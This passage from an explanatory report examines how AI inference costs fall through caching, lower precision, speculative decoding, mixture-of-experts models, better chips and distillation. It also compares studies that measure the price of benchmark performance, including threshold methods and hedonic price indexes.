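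Software matters as much as memory here. In one test on another open-weight model, MiniMax M3, the server had split its cache among groups of chips and often sent a returning session to a group that did not hold its history. The server reused 28.8% of the input when it could have reused 96.0%, so it processed about 18 times as much input as necessary.

WEKA, which sells storage, and the cloud company Nebius ran a similar test with 512 coding sessions on one server with eight B300 chips. According to Nexithon Technologies, adding shared storage for old caches raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. Without it, 60% of the prompt processing was repeated work. WEKA has an interest in that result, but the result is consistent with the MiniMax case on how expensive a missed cache is.

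Reusing a cache unchanged does not lower quality, but some providers may also compress caches, which can lower it. The large cuts to cached-input prices in 2026 fit OpenAI's statement that caching got cheaper. Cheaper caching can also make longer agent sessions affordable, so a model can finish tasks that its maker would otherwise have had to cut off.

### Lower precision and speculative decoding

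Labs have usually trained models with 16 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits halves the memory a model needs and the data a chip reads for each token, and rounding to 4 bits halves both again. If the hypothetical server above stored parameters and caches in half the space, each of its 32 users would get tokens twice as fast and the cost would fall from $1.46 to $0.73.

Rounding adds small errors. The loss of quality is usually slight at 8 bits, but it can be noticeable at 4 bits unless the lab trains the model with the rounding already in place. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 running Qwen3.5 at 4 bits delivered 12 times as much work per dollar as NVIDIA's H100, whose memory is two generations older. That gain comes from both a better chip and lower precision, so it doesn't show how much the rounding saved. SemiAnalysis checks the accuracy of every result it publishes,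 which rules out a large hidden loss of quality. Customers of closed models have no such check, because labs do not disclose the precision at which they run them.

Speculative decoding exploits the fact that checking several tokens takes one pass through the parameters, while writing them takes one pass each. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and adds one token of its own. If the draft model guesses k tokens and each has a probability p of acceptance, the expected number of tokens per pass is:

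1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ = (1 − pᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − p)

With four guesses and an acceptance probability of p = 0.8, the large model produces 3.36 tokens per pass. If each guess costs 5% as much as a pass of the large model, the four guesses add 20% to the cost of the pass, but the cost per token still falls by a factor of 2.8. With p = 0.5 it falls by a factor of only 1.6, so code and other predictable text gain more than unusual text. In the exact version of the method, the rule for accepting guesses preserves the large model's output distribution, so quality does not suffer. The gain shrinks in very large batches, where the chip has little spare computing capacity for checking guesses that it then rejects.

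Which chip is cheaper can depend on how the model is served. Quilici and colleagues report that, for a time, NVIDIA's B200 did much worse than AMD's competing MI355X on the open-weight model Kimi K3. The model was too big for one B200 server, and the serving software could not combine speculative decoding with the method for splitting the model across servers.

Neither technique makes a model more capable. Both free computing time that a lab can use for longer reasoning at the same price.

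### Using part of the model for each token

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups called experts. For each token, a small component called a router picks a few experts to use. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token. It therefore needs roughly as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 49 billion parameters. The experts it doesn't use for a given token hold knowledge and skills for other kinds of text.

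Memory use does not fall in the same way, because all the experts have to stay loaded. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up 1.6 terabytes, so providers have to spread it over several chips. Different users' tokens also go to different experts, so a server needs a large batch to keep every expert busy, and it has to send data between chips at every layer. Fast links between chips can therefore matter more than the speed of each chip.

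A mixture-of-experts model usually performs better than an ordinary model with the same number of active parameters, but worse than one with the same total number. Labs can cut the number of active parameters to lower the price, or keep it constant and add experts to raise capability. The total can be very large. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

### What better chips add

Memory and links between chips limit much of this work, so the usual measure of a chip, its arithmetic operations per second, is a poor guide to how much inference it can do. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, introduced an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip can handle, relative to NVIDIA's GB300. According to Nexithon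 Technologies, the GB300 scores about 25 times as high as the H100 on agent workloads, although it does only 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic. GB300 chips in linked groups of 72 also have about 1.9 times the estimated capacity per chip of B300s in groups of eight, although both use the same generation of silicon. These results come from a model of the workload, and Li did not time the chips running it.

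In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li then combined the index with data on chip sales. Capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The lower figure is close to one in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, where You estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

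Li's two growth rates cover the same chips but weight them differently. Suppose a company owns 100 H100s and 40 GB300s and buys 100 more GB300s. A GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, so the company's capacity by that measure grows from 200 to 450, or 2.25-fold. On agent workloads, a GB300 counts as 25 H100s, so capacity grows from 1,100 to 3,600, or 3.3-fold. If the company owned only GB300s, both measures would grow at the same rate. The gap between Li's rates of 4.6 and 2.6 will therefore close as the old chips become a negligible part of the total, unless the next generations again improve memory and links faster than arithmetic.

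Growth in capacity is not the same as a fall in cost, because some of it comes from buying more chips. Gains in capacity per dollar or per unit of electricity matter more for costs. NVIDIA says, based on SemiAnalysis data, that its GB300 racks have up to 35 times lower cost per token than its Hopper chips, the H100 and H200 generation. It also cites AA-AgentPerf, an Artificial Analysis benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can run at once within speed targets.

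| Comparison | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 against H100, per chip, agent workloads | about 25× | Epoch AI's estimate, reported by Nexithon Technologies |
| B300 at 4 bits against H100, per dollar, Qwen3.5 | 12× | Quilici and colleagues, measured |
| GB300 racks against H200, agents per megawatt, DeepSeek V4 Pro | up to 20× | NVIDIA, on AA-AgentPerf |
| GB300 racks against Hopper, cost per token | up to 35× | NVIDIA, on SemiAnalysis data |

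NVIDIA's two figures are best cases chosen for its marketing. Quilici and colleagues also found that eight-chip servers delivered more per dollar than 72-chip racks on MiniMax M3, which has 432 billion parameters, partly because nobody had yet tuned the software to spread that model over so many chips. A gain of about ten times per dollar over chips from 2022 and 2023 seems a safer summary than 35 times. Providers get that gain only by replacing their old chips.

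Better chips do not change a model's answers, and a lab can use them to serve larger models as easily as cheaper ones.

### Small models trained by large ones

In distillation, a lab trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's finished answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which carry more information than the answers alone. Because the student has far fewer active parameters, it costs less to run per token.

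A distilled model tends to do best on the kinds of tasks in its training data. With fewer parameters than the model it learned from, it can store fewer rare facts, and it often does worse on unusual requests. Benchmark scores tend to overstate its overall ability because benchmarks consist of the tasks that labs are most likely to include in the training data.

Unlike the other techniques, distillation needs a stronger model to exist already, and a student seldom surpasses its teacher at the skills it learned from it. A lab that cuts costs tenfold through distillation therefore cannot simply use the same method to build a better flagship. GPT-6 Sol, Luna and Astra were trained with similar methods, but this does not establish whether the cheaper models' training data included Astra's outputs.

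### Finishing in fewer tokens

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run if it uses many more tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters, outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, a conventional model with 72 billion parameters released seven and a half months earlier. But it cost more to run because its price per token was similar and its reasoning used many more tokens.

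Labs can reduce the number of tokens through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. A simple reward subtracts a penalty for length:

reward = 1 if the task succeeds (0 if not) − λ × thousands of tokens used

With λ = 0.02, using another 10,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.2, so continuing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. The penalty removes repetition and needless checking on easy tasks, but it also trains the model to give up on hard tasks when a long attempt might still have worked. A lab can reduce this problem by applying a smaller penalty at higher effort settings. That would produce the pattern seen in Opus 5.5, which costs less than Opus 5 at its default setting but uses more tokens at "max".

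Agents become cheaper to run when they finish tasks in fewer turns. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, gives a range of 20 to 100 turns for agent tasks. The model rereads its whole history at each turn, so the total number of cached tokens it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Cutting a task from 100 turns to 80, a 20% reduction, cuts those reads by about 36%.

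A model that needs fewer tokens for easy tasks can also get further on hard ones within the same token limit. Shorter solutions therefore make a model more capable whenever the limit, rather than its skill, was holding it back.

### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

Many of these techniques also affect how much computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. Researchers describe two kinds of improvement in training. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the computing power needed to reach an existing level of capability. Progress at the frontier is how much better methods improve the best models for a given amount of computing power.

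Catch-up progress is easier to measure, since it needs only release dates, scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress also requires estimating how well the methods of a few years ago would have done with today's computing power. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's score equals k × log(training compute) + b, where b stands for the quality of its methods. They estimated k from 12 of Meta's Llama models and treated the rise in b over time as progress. Their estimate of progress is therefore sensitive to k, and so to those few Llama models.

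Catching up is probably faster than going first, because a lab that follows can distill the leader's model or train on its outputs, and it knows that the goal is reachable. Rapid catch-up can therefore make existing abilities much cheaper even when the frontier moves slowly, so it is weak evidence about how fast the frontier is moving.

One estimate of catch-up progress covers models released between 2023 and 2025. It uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. For each score threshold, in steps of five points, the author found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in the compute required to reach that score.

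| Score reached | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 16.6× |
| 40 | 6 | 16.5× |
| 45 | 6 | about 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1× |
| 60 | 2 | 5.7× |

The compute needed for a given score fell by a median of 16× a year across thresholds. A log-scale average that gave more weight to thresholds with more data was 57× a year, which the author rounds to 60×. At these rates, the compute needed halves every two to three months. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues found a fall of about 3× a year between 2012 and 2023, but it covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, and so missed gains from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

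The author's overall estimate was about 20× a year, lower than the headline figure, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2× and 200×. The author was cautious partly because the fall in inference prices suggested slower progress.

When the author published the estimate, the main objection was the spread between thresholds. A critic argued that the method was too unstable to trust because its results ran from about 2× to 30,000×, and reached absurd values in the quadrillions when the data included less certain compute estimates. The row for a score of 45 shows how such numbers arise. Its record-setters all appeared within seven months of 2025. The fitted line falls about 330-fold over those months, and the method extends that fall to a full year. The author replied that the spread was a reason to doubt any particular number, but that most results were still well above 3×.

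The critic also suspected that the results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models whose makers had used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. An inefficient starting point makes later efficiency gains look larger. When the author removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the claim had been wrong, but noted that this was still a large change from removing two models, and preferred the median. The dataset also leaves out some closed models because they have no compute estimates. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, which would make the later fall look less steep.

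Other objections are harder to answer with the same data. Newer models may score higher because their makers tuned them to the benchmarks, or because the training data included test questions. Reasoning models also shift some of the compute from training to inference. A model that needs a tenth of the training compute but ten times the tokens per answer counts as a tenfold improvement by this method, although its users may pay more. The estimate therefore probably overstates how much the price of a finished task has fallen.

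The two sides disagreed less than their argument suggests. Both forecast how much compute it would take, by 29 September 2026, to train a model that scored 65 on the index. Their baseline was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The author expected the compute needed to fall 20-fold, and the critic expected it to fall nearly 13-fold. Current index scores can't show which forecast was right because the scale has changed. DeepSeek's model scored 65.9 in 2025, while Opus 5.5 led the index in September 2026 with 58.

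## The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score

Customers experience catch-up progress as a fall in the price of performance they could already buy. Researchers usually measure that fall with the threshold method. They choose a score on a benchmark, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a line to the decline. In the notation of the cost–capability curve, the price of a score S at date t is:

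P_t(S) = the smallest c(m, e) among models on sale at date t with s(m, e) ≥ S

The curve gives the best score for a given amount of money, and P_t(S) gives the least money for a given score. This price stays level until a seller cuts a price or a cheaper model reaches the score, and then it drops in a step. To turn the steps into a single rate, researchers fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price:

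ln P_t(S) = a − b × t

With t in years, the price falls by a factor of e^b each year, so a slope of b = 2.3 means a tenfold fall.

### Early estimates from token prices

Appenzeller (2024) proposed the rule that the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold a year in *Welcome to LLMflation*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He measured performance with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. In November 2021 OpenAI's GPT-3 was the only model on sale that scored 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, reached the same score for $0.06, a thousandth of the price. GPT-4 was the first model to score 83, in March 2023, and the price of that score fell about 62-fold in 20 months, or about 12-fold a year.

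In 2025 Epoch AI applied the method to six benchmarks and found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by between 9× and 900× a year. One of the benchmarks was GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. The table covers four scores on that exam, with prices per million tokens and yearly rates derived from Epoch AI's fitted lines.

| Score | First model to reach it | Cheapest model at the end | Time between | Yearly fall |
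|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | GPT-4, $37.50 | Phi 4, $0.12 | 21 months | 40× |
| 50% | GPT-4 Turbo, $15.00 | Phi 4, $0.12 | 13 months | about 47× |
| 53% | GPT-4o, $7.50 | Phi 4, $0.12 | 7 months | about 900× |
| 56% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $6.00 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, $0.18 | 8 months | about 250× |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 53% changes the starting model from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. The price then falls 63-fold instead of 125-fold, but in about half the time. Extrapolating that seven-month decline to a full year gives the 900× figure. Epoch AI noted that the fastest declines were the most recent and doubted that they would last.

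The fitted line can also differ substantially from the actual prices. At the 33% threshold, the price fell from $37.50 to $0.12, or about 26× a year. The fitted line gives 40× a year because it starts at $53 and ends at $0.08.

A low threshold can also hide improvements in quality. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%, and GPT-4's 33% was not far above that. Phi 4 was a cheaper replacement for GPT-4, but it scored 53%, so a buyer in 2024 was also getting a much better model.

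Both estimates use token prices. Reasoning models write far more text than GPT-4 did, so where the cheapest model to reach the score is a reasoning model, the estimates overstate how much the cost of an answer has fallen.

### Epoch AI's estimate of 13× a year

Emberson and Roodman corrected this in September 2026 by measuring cost per question. Their report for Epoch AI, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. On average, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023.

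After one quarter, 53% of the original price remains. After four quarters, 0.53⁴ remains, or about 7.9%. The yearly fall is therefore 1 ÷ 0.53⁴ ≈ 12.7, which Epoch AI rounds to 13×. In their summary of the report, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, break the average down:

| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 47% | 13× |
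| Games | 39–43% | 7–10× |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19× |
| Any score, when a model first reaches it | 66% | 75× |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7× |

The quarterly price declines for games and mathematics differ by only about ten percentage points, but because the declines compound, the price of a mathematics score falls roughly twice as far over a year as the price of a games score.

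If the decline slows evenly between the rates in the last two rows, a price falls about 350-fold over the first two years, compared with about 5,600-fold at the initial rate and only 22-fold at the final rate. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for performance that nobody else offers, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Even if every score goes through the same decline, a study that follows many newly reached scores will find a faster fall than one that follows old scores. This probably explains part of Epoch AI's 900× in 2025, since that line covers only the first seven months after GPT-4o reached its score.

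Roodman and Bye use a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond as their example. They estimate that OpenAI's o3 reached it for about $0.30 a question and that GPT-5.6 Luna later reached it for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. By their dates this took just under 18 months, so the price fell 67% a quarter, or about 80-fold a year. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, it would have fallen only about 47-fold in that time. In this example the initial pace continued for a year and a half, so the fall is much steeper than the average it illustrates.

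Part of the 725-fold fall probably came from a price cut on an unchanged model. At Luna's launch price of $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 buys at most 67 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. After OpenAI cut the price by 80%, the same amount buys up to 333. If the estimate uses the lower price, the cut accounts for a factor of 5 and the change from o3 to Luna accounts for the remaining factor of 145.

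Costs also fell less regularly than a single rate suggests. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026), the report's main GPQA threshold was 81.25%, and costs followed different paths on other benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, so a yearly rate fitted to these data describes neither period.

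By Epoch AI's count, the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13× a year, which is 4 times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing, 6 times as fast as computing and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries. These multiples compare rates on a logarithmic scale. Battery prices fell about 100-fold from 1991 to 2024, so they took roughly 18 years to fall as far as the price of an AI score falls in one. TechSpot notes that the series for computing ends in 2001 and the one for electricity in 1973, and that the AI figures from before 2023 are estimates. A benchmark score is also further from what the customer wants than a unit of battery capacity is. Roodman and Bye concede that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market and to how that compares with other technologies. They still consider the numbers reasonably representative, though not exact.

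Tabarrok (2026) sums up the trend as "Smarter and cheaper" in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, an economist's post on the report. The price of reaching a fixed score is evidence only for the "cheaper" part.

### How much comes from better algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues found a slower fall, of 5× to 10× a year, in data from April 2024 to November 2025. For each model they multiplied the tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, which left the models that a buyer choosing on cost would consider. On these they estimated one equation for all scores at once:

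ln(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + β₂ × t

Here β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs, and β₂ measures how the cost changes over time for a given score. The yearly fall is e^(−β₂). These are their results, with 90% confidence intervals for the main estimates:

| Benchmark | Models on the price frontier | All models | Open-weight models on the frontier | The same, without hardware gains |
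|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 3.8× | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| AIME practice exams | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 7.0× | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7–32.2) | 1.6× | too few models | too few models |

"5× to 10×" is a rough summary of these numbers. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes no price decline. The researchers also had no record of past prices for cached tokens, which make up much of the cost of such repairs, so they applied current prices to older runs.

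To isolate algorithmic progress, meaning a fall in the amount of computation a task needs, they started with open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to hardware costs. The price of reaching a given score with these models fell 4.6× a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7× a year on the AIME exams. They used an earlier estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of hardware performance falls 30% a year. Removing that effect leaves algorithmic progress of about 3× a year (4.6 × 0.7 ≈ 3.2 and 4.7 × 0.7 ≈ 3.3), which includes gains from distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and better training data. They attribute the extra fall in closed models' prices to competition squeezing margins.

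The 3× estimate is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8× on GPQA Diamond and 1.4× to 7.9× on the AIME exams. It also depends on including only frontier models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA score fell 1.2× a year, less than the 1.4× expected from cheaper hardware alone. This is probably because many developers of open models were aiming for something other than a cheap GPQA score, rather than because algorithms got worse.

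The 30% annual hardware figure matters just as much. Recent chips have improved inference much faster than that, as comparisons of NVIDIA's B300 and H100 show. If the hardware cost of serving a model had halved every year, algorithms would account for a gain of about 2.3×. Most providers were probably still using older chips during the study period, so the true hardware adjustment may lie between the 30% figure and a yearly halving of cost.

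The single equation also assumes that the price of reaching every score falls at the same rate, but the researchers' results contradict this. When they split models into groups by GPQA score, the price fell 31× a year in the highest group and 1.7× in the lowest. Cheaper hardware alone would produce a decline nearly as fast as the lowest group's. High scores tend to be newly reached, so the pattern agrees with Epoch AI's later finding that prices fall fastest soon after models first reach a score.

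Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower estimates, compared with Epoch AI's of 2025, to counting the tokens each answer used, leaving out the first years of the market, and having almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Their estimates are closer to the 2026 estimate of 13×, which lies inside their interval for the AIME exams and just outside the one for GPQA Diamond. Their data end before the large price cuts of 2026. They also cite the cost-of-pass estimates of Erol and colleagues, which range from 3.2× a year on the 2024 AIME to 24.5× on MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems. Rates can therefore differ more than sevenfold even between two mathematics tests measured in the same way. Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model on each benchmark rose 3× to 18× a year.

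### Cheap outliers and contaminated tests

The threshold method tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches the score, and that model may be unusual. For all three benchmarks in the table above, prices have clearly fallen more slowly across all models than along the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers who ignore the frontier on one benchmark may be optimising for speed or other skills, so slower price falls among their models need not mean slower progress. But a customer who needs those other skills can't use the cheapest model that reaches the GPQA score, and will save less.

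The cheapest model to reach a score can also have done so by luck. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and a model that would answer 78% of them correctly in the long run has roughly a one-in-seven chance of reaching 81.25% in a single run. With ten such models on the market, the chance that at least one passes is about 80%, and the method would record the price of the cheapest one that did. Repeated runs reduce this problem, and Epoch AI runs many models 8 to 16 times per benchmark. Repeated runs can't remove the bias that arises when a lab tunes a small model for exam questions.

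The measured fall in price also depends on which prices researchers count. Gundlach and colleagues excluded models with a price of zero, which they took to be promotions, and this makes the measured fall slower. They also excluded price rises that occurred when cheap hosts dropped an old model, which makes the measured fall faster, although buyers who depended on those hosts did pay more.

The estimated rate of price decline also depends on how the trend line is fitted. On WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, the cost of a given score up to mid-2025 halved every 2.4 months if the fit treats all the scatter as error in the costs, and every 1.7 months if it treats the scatter as error in the dates. Those rates correspond to falls of about 33× and 146× a year. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises with little more than a year of data, the same two choices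 give 31× and over 3,000× a year. Short, scattered series can't support a precise yearly rate, and published rates are hard to compare unless the fitting method is given.

Benchmark contamination makes the price of a fixed score appear to fall faster than it did. A small model that recalls leaked answers reaches the threshold at a small model's price, and because a benchmark has more time to leak as it ages, the distortion tends to grow towards the end of the series. Appenzeller warned that models could easily be contaminated with MMLU questions or deliberately trained on them, but judged the overall result valid. An error in the scores would have to be very large to account for all of a thousandfold fall, but a much smaller one could make a fall of 6× a year look like 10×.

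SWE-bench Verified has the same problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead. But Sun and colleagues found that the original SWE-Bench Pro also leaked answers.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tested how much benchmark contamination can affect a price series by building a quality-adjusted price index for the whole market and then removing the benchmarks that an audit had flagged as contaminated. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but the yearly change in the index moved by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6 a year. The index depends on the distances between the models' quality scores, which changed even though their order hardly did. A stable ranking therefore doesn't show that a price trend is sound.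 The threshold method could have a similar problem, because a few points on a score decide which cheap models pass.

### From exam questions to finished work

Most of the scores in these studies come from short questions with one right answer, which a computer can mark at almost no cost. In ordinary work, someone may have to write the instructions, retry failures and check the result. A reader of Roodman and Bye's summary objected that, because of this extra work, the price of completed, checkable work would fall much more slowly than 13× a year. Another reader asked how much of the fall came from AI companies selling at a loss.

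We can quantify the objection about checking with the formula for cost per success. Suppose o3 and Luna both answer 75% of questions correctly, and a person spends a dollar's worth of time checking each answer.

| | o3 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cost per question | $0.30 | $0.0004 | 725-fold |
| Cost per correct answer, free checking | $0.40 | $0.0005 | 725-fold |
| Cost per correct answer, $1 checking | $1.73 | $1.33 | 1.3-fold |

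When a person is paid to check the model's output, almost all of the remaining cost is that person's time, which even a free model would not reduce. For this kind of work, a more capable model can save more money than a cheaper one.

Longer tasks are getting cheaper as well as exam questions, at least in the cost of running the model. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, published in August 2026 by a company that works with neuroscience data, applies the threshold method to the Artificial Analysis index. Multi-step agent tasks make up 34% of that index and coding another 24%, and Artificial Analysis measures the cost of each task, including the extra tokens that agents use. One level of performance cost $1.22 a task in February and $0.022 in August, a 56-fold fall in under six months. Over a full year, the fall was about 30-fold. The 56-fold figure is again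 a recent, steep case, and OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% during that period.

The index still relies on tasks that a fixed rule or another model can grade. Zhu counted tokens per completed task across the market, instead of following the cheapest model, and found that the price buyers paid had stopped falling. Both results can be true because not all buyers switch to the cheapest adequate model, and those who choose reasoning models use more tokens.

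CatalystNeuro also describes savings on a job of its own, which carried over because the job closely resembled a benchmark. The company wanted to know how often scientists reuse datasets from a public archive, so it needed to ask a model the same question about some ten thousand papers. At March prices, a full pass at the chosen level of capability would have cost several thousand dollars. In August it cost a little over a hundred, and the company could analyse the whole collection instead of a sample.

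## Price indexes for the whole market

The threshold method follows one model at a time, the cheapest that reaches a chosen score. A national statistics office that wants to track prices across the whole market needs an index that covers every model on sale. Because the models keep changing, a plain average of their prices mixes price changes with changes in quality. Economists have two standard remedies, which give very different results for language models.

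### Matched models and hedonic regression

A matched-model index averages each model's price change from one month to the next, using only models on sale in both months. A new model has no price for the previous month, so it enters the index only in its second month. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics treats software this way in the consumer price index, without adjusting for quality.

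Suppose a lab releases three models, four months apart, with capabilities of 1, 2 and 4 on some scale, and charges nearly the same for each. These are their prices per million tokens:

| Model | Capability | Month 0 | Month 4 | Month 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $10.00 | $9.90 | $9.80 |
| B | 2 | not on sale | $9.80 | $9.70 |
| C | 4 | not on sale | not on sale | $9.60 |

The matched-model index falls about 1% by month 4, when it covers only model A, and another 1% by month 8, when it covers A and B. Over the same period, the lowest price per unit of capability falls 76%, from $10.00 to $4.90 and then to $2.40. Nearly all of that fall happens when B and C arrive, and the index leaves it out because the new models have no earlier prices to compare with.

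According to Woolf's timeline of list prices, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded GPT-5.5 in June 2026 at the same prices for input, output and cached input. A matched-model index would therefore show no change, however much better Sol was. Economists had the same problem with microprocessors. Zhu recounts that the official matched-model index understated the fall in chip prices once manufacturers stopped cutting the prices of chips already on sale.

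Dividing price by capability, as in the example, assumes that a model twice as capable is worth twice as much. A hedonic index drops that assumption and estimates from actual prices how much more the better models cost. It uses a regression on all the models on sale:

log price = α + β × capability + month effect + error

The constant α is the log price of a model with zero capability in the first month. The coefficient β is how much the log price rises with each extra unit of capability within the same month. If β is 0.69, each extra unit doubles the price. The month effect is how much more or less a model of the same capability costs in that month than in the first. The error covers everything else that affects a model's price, such as its speed or its maker's reputation.

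The month effects, converted out of logarithms, are the price index. From one month to the next they change by:

change in month effect = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

If average prices stay the same while average capability rises by one unit, and β is 0.69, the index halves, whereas a matched-model index would show no change.

### Forty percent a year, in steps

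Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, covering February 2024 to August 2026. Most of the price history comes from archived web pages. Each price is an average of the input and output prices, weighted three to one toward input, and excludes discounts for caching, batch processing and large contracts.

The regression also needs one capability number per model, and no single benchmark covers them all. Zhu borrowed a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. If s is a model's score on a benchmark, as a proportion, the method assumes that:

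ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = discrimination × (capability − difficulty) + error

Difficulty and discrimination are properties of the benchmark, and discrimination is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Zhu fitted this equation to 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks to estimate the capability of 782 models. Ten benchmarks, called anchors, have scores from both older and newer models and keep the scale comparable across generations. The main results use the 496 models that have prices and a capability estimate on both versions of the scale, one with some suspect anchors and one without them.

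From January 2025 to July 2026, the hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year in log price, or about 40%, while the matched-model index fell by 0.07, or 7%. The 95% confidence interval for the hedonic decline is 10% to 59% a year, so the difference between the two methods is much better established than the exact hedonic rate.

The quality-adjusted price fell entirely because models improved. The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logs, while their average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months. At the regression's estimate of β, that gain was equivalent to a price fall of 0.58 a year, which leaves a net fall of 0.51.

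The decline also came in steps. Three months account for 63% of it:

| Month | Fall in log price | Main new models |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 0.15 | DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini |
| May 2025 | 0.10 | GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano |
| September 2025 | 0.23 | GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano |

In each of these months, models already on sale moved the index by no more than 0.002 in either direction. Most of the new models responsible for the changes were small, cheap versions of larger ones, and DeepSeek-R1 was an open-weight model from a Chinese competitor. Zhu attributes 43% of the September change to GPT-5 nano alone.

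The index rose by 0.05 from January to July 2026, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. A fall of 0.19 over seven months would be about 28% a year, so prices may still have been declining at a moderate pace. The yearly rate depends heavily on the dates chosen because so much of the change comes in a few months. Starting one month later, after the February step, lowers it from 0.51 to 0.43.

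Zhu's first version ended in August 2026 and reported a fall of 0.73 a year. The November revision ends in July, because August was the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. Of the 295 listings in July, 286 disappeared in August, and 233 of August's 242 listings were new. The median price change was zero among the 203 models with prices in both months, so the August drop came mainly from the change of source. Zhu dropped August after seeing its result, but this is not a reason for suspicion because it made the reported fall smaller.

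### Same ranking, different rate

Zhu's capability numbers are estimates, and the rate depends on how the regression handles their errors. The headline method draws 20 plausible capability values for each model, which tends to make β too small, because the draws ignore prices. Another method treats each estimate as exact, and a third pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered the market in the same month. Zhu does not know which is right. The yearly falls in log price, with percentages in brackets, are:

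| Method | All ten anchors | Without the six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (headline) | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) |
| Uncertain estimates pulled towards the average | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) |

On the six suspect anchor benchmarks, models from different years score differently even when their estimated capability is the same. This could be because newer models saw the questions in training, although models from different years differ in other ways too. The six include MMLU and GPQA Diamond, which the threshold studies also use.

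Removing them barely changes how the models rank, but it lowers the yearly fall from 0.89 to 0.38 when the regression treats estimates as exact. A hypothetical case with two older models, P and Q, and a new one, R, shows how the distances between models can change the rate while their order stays the same:

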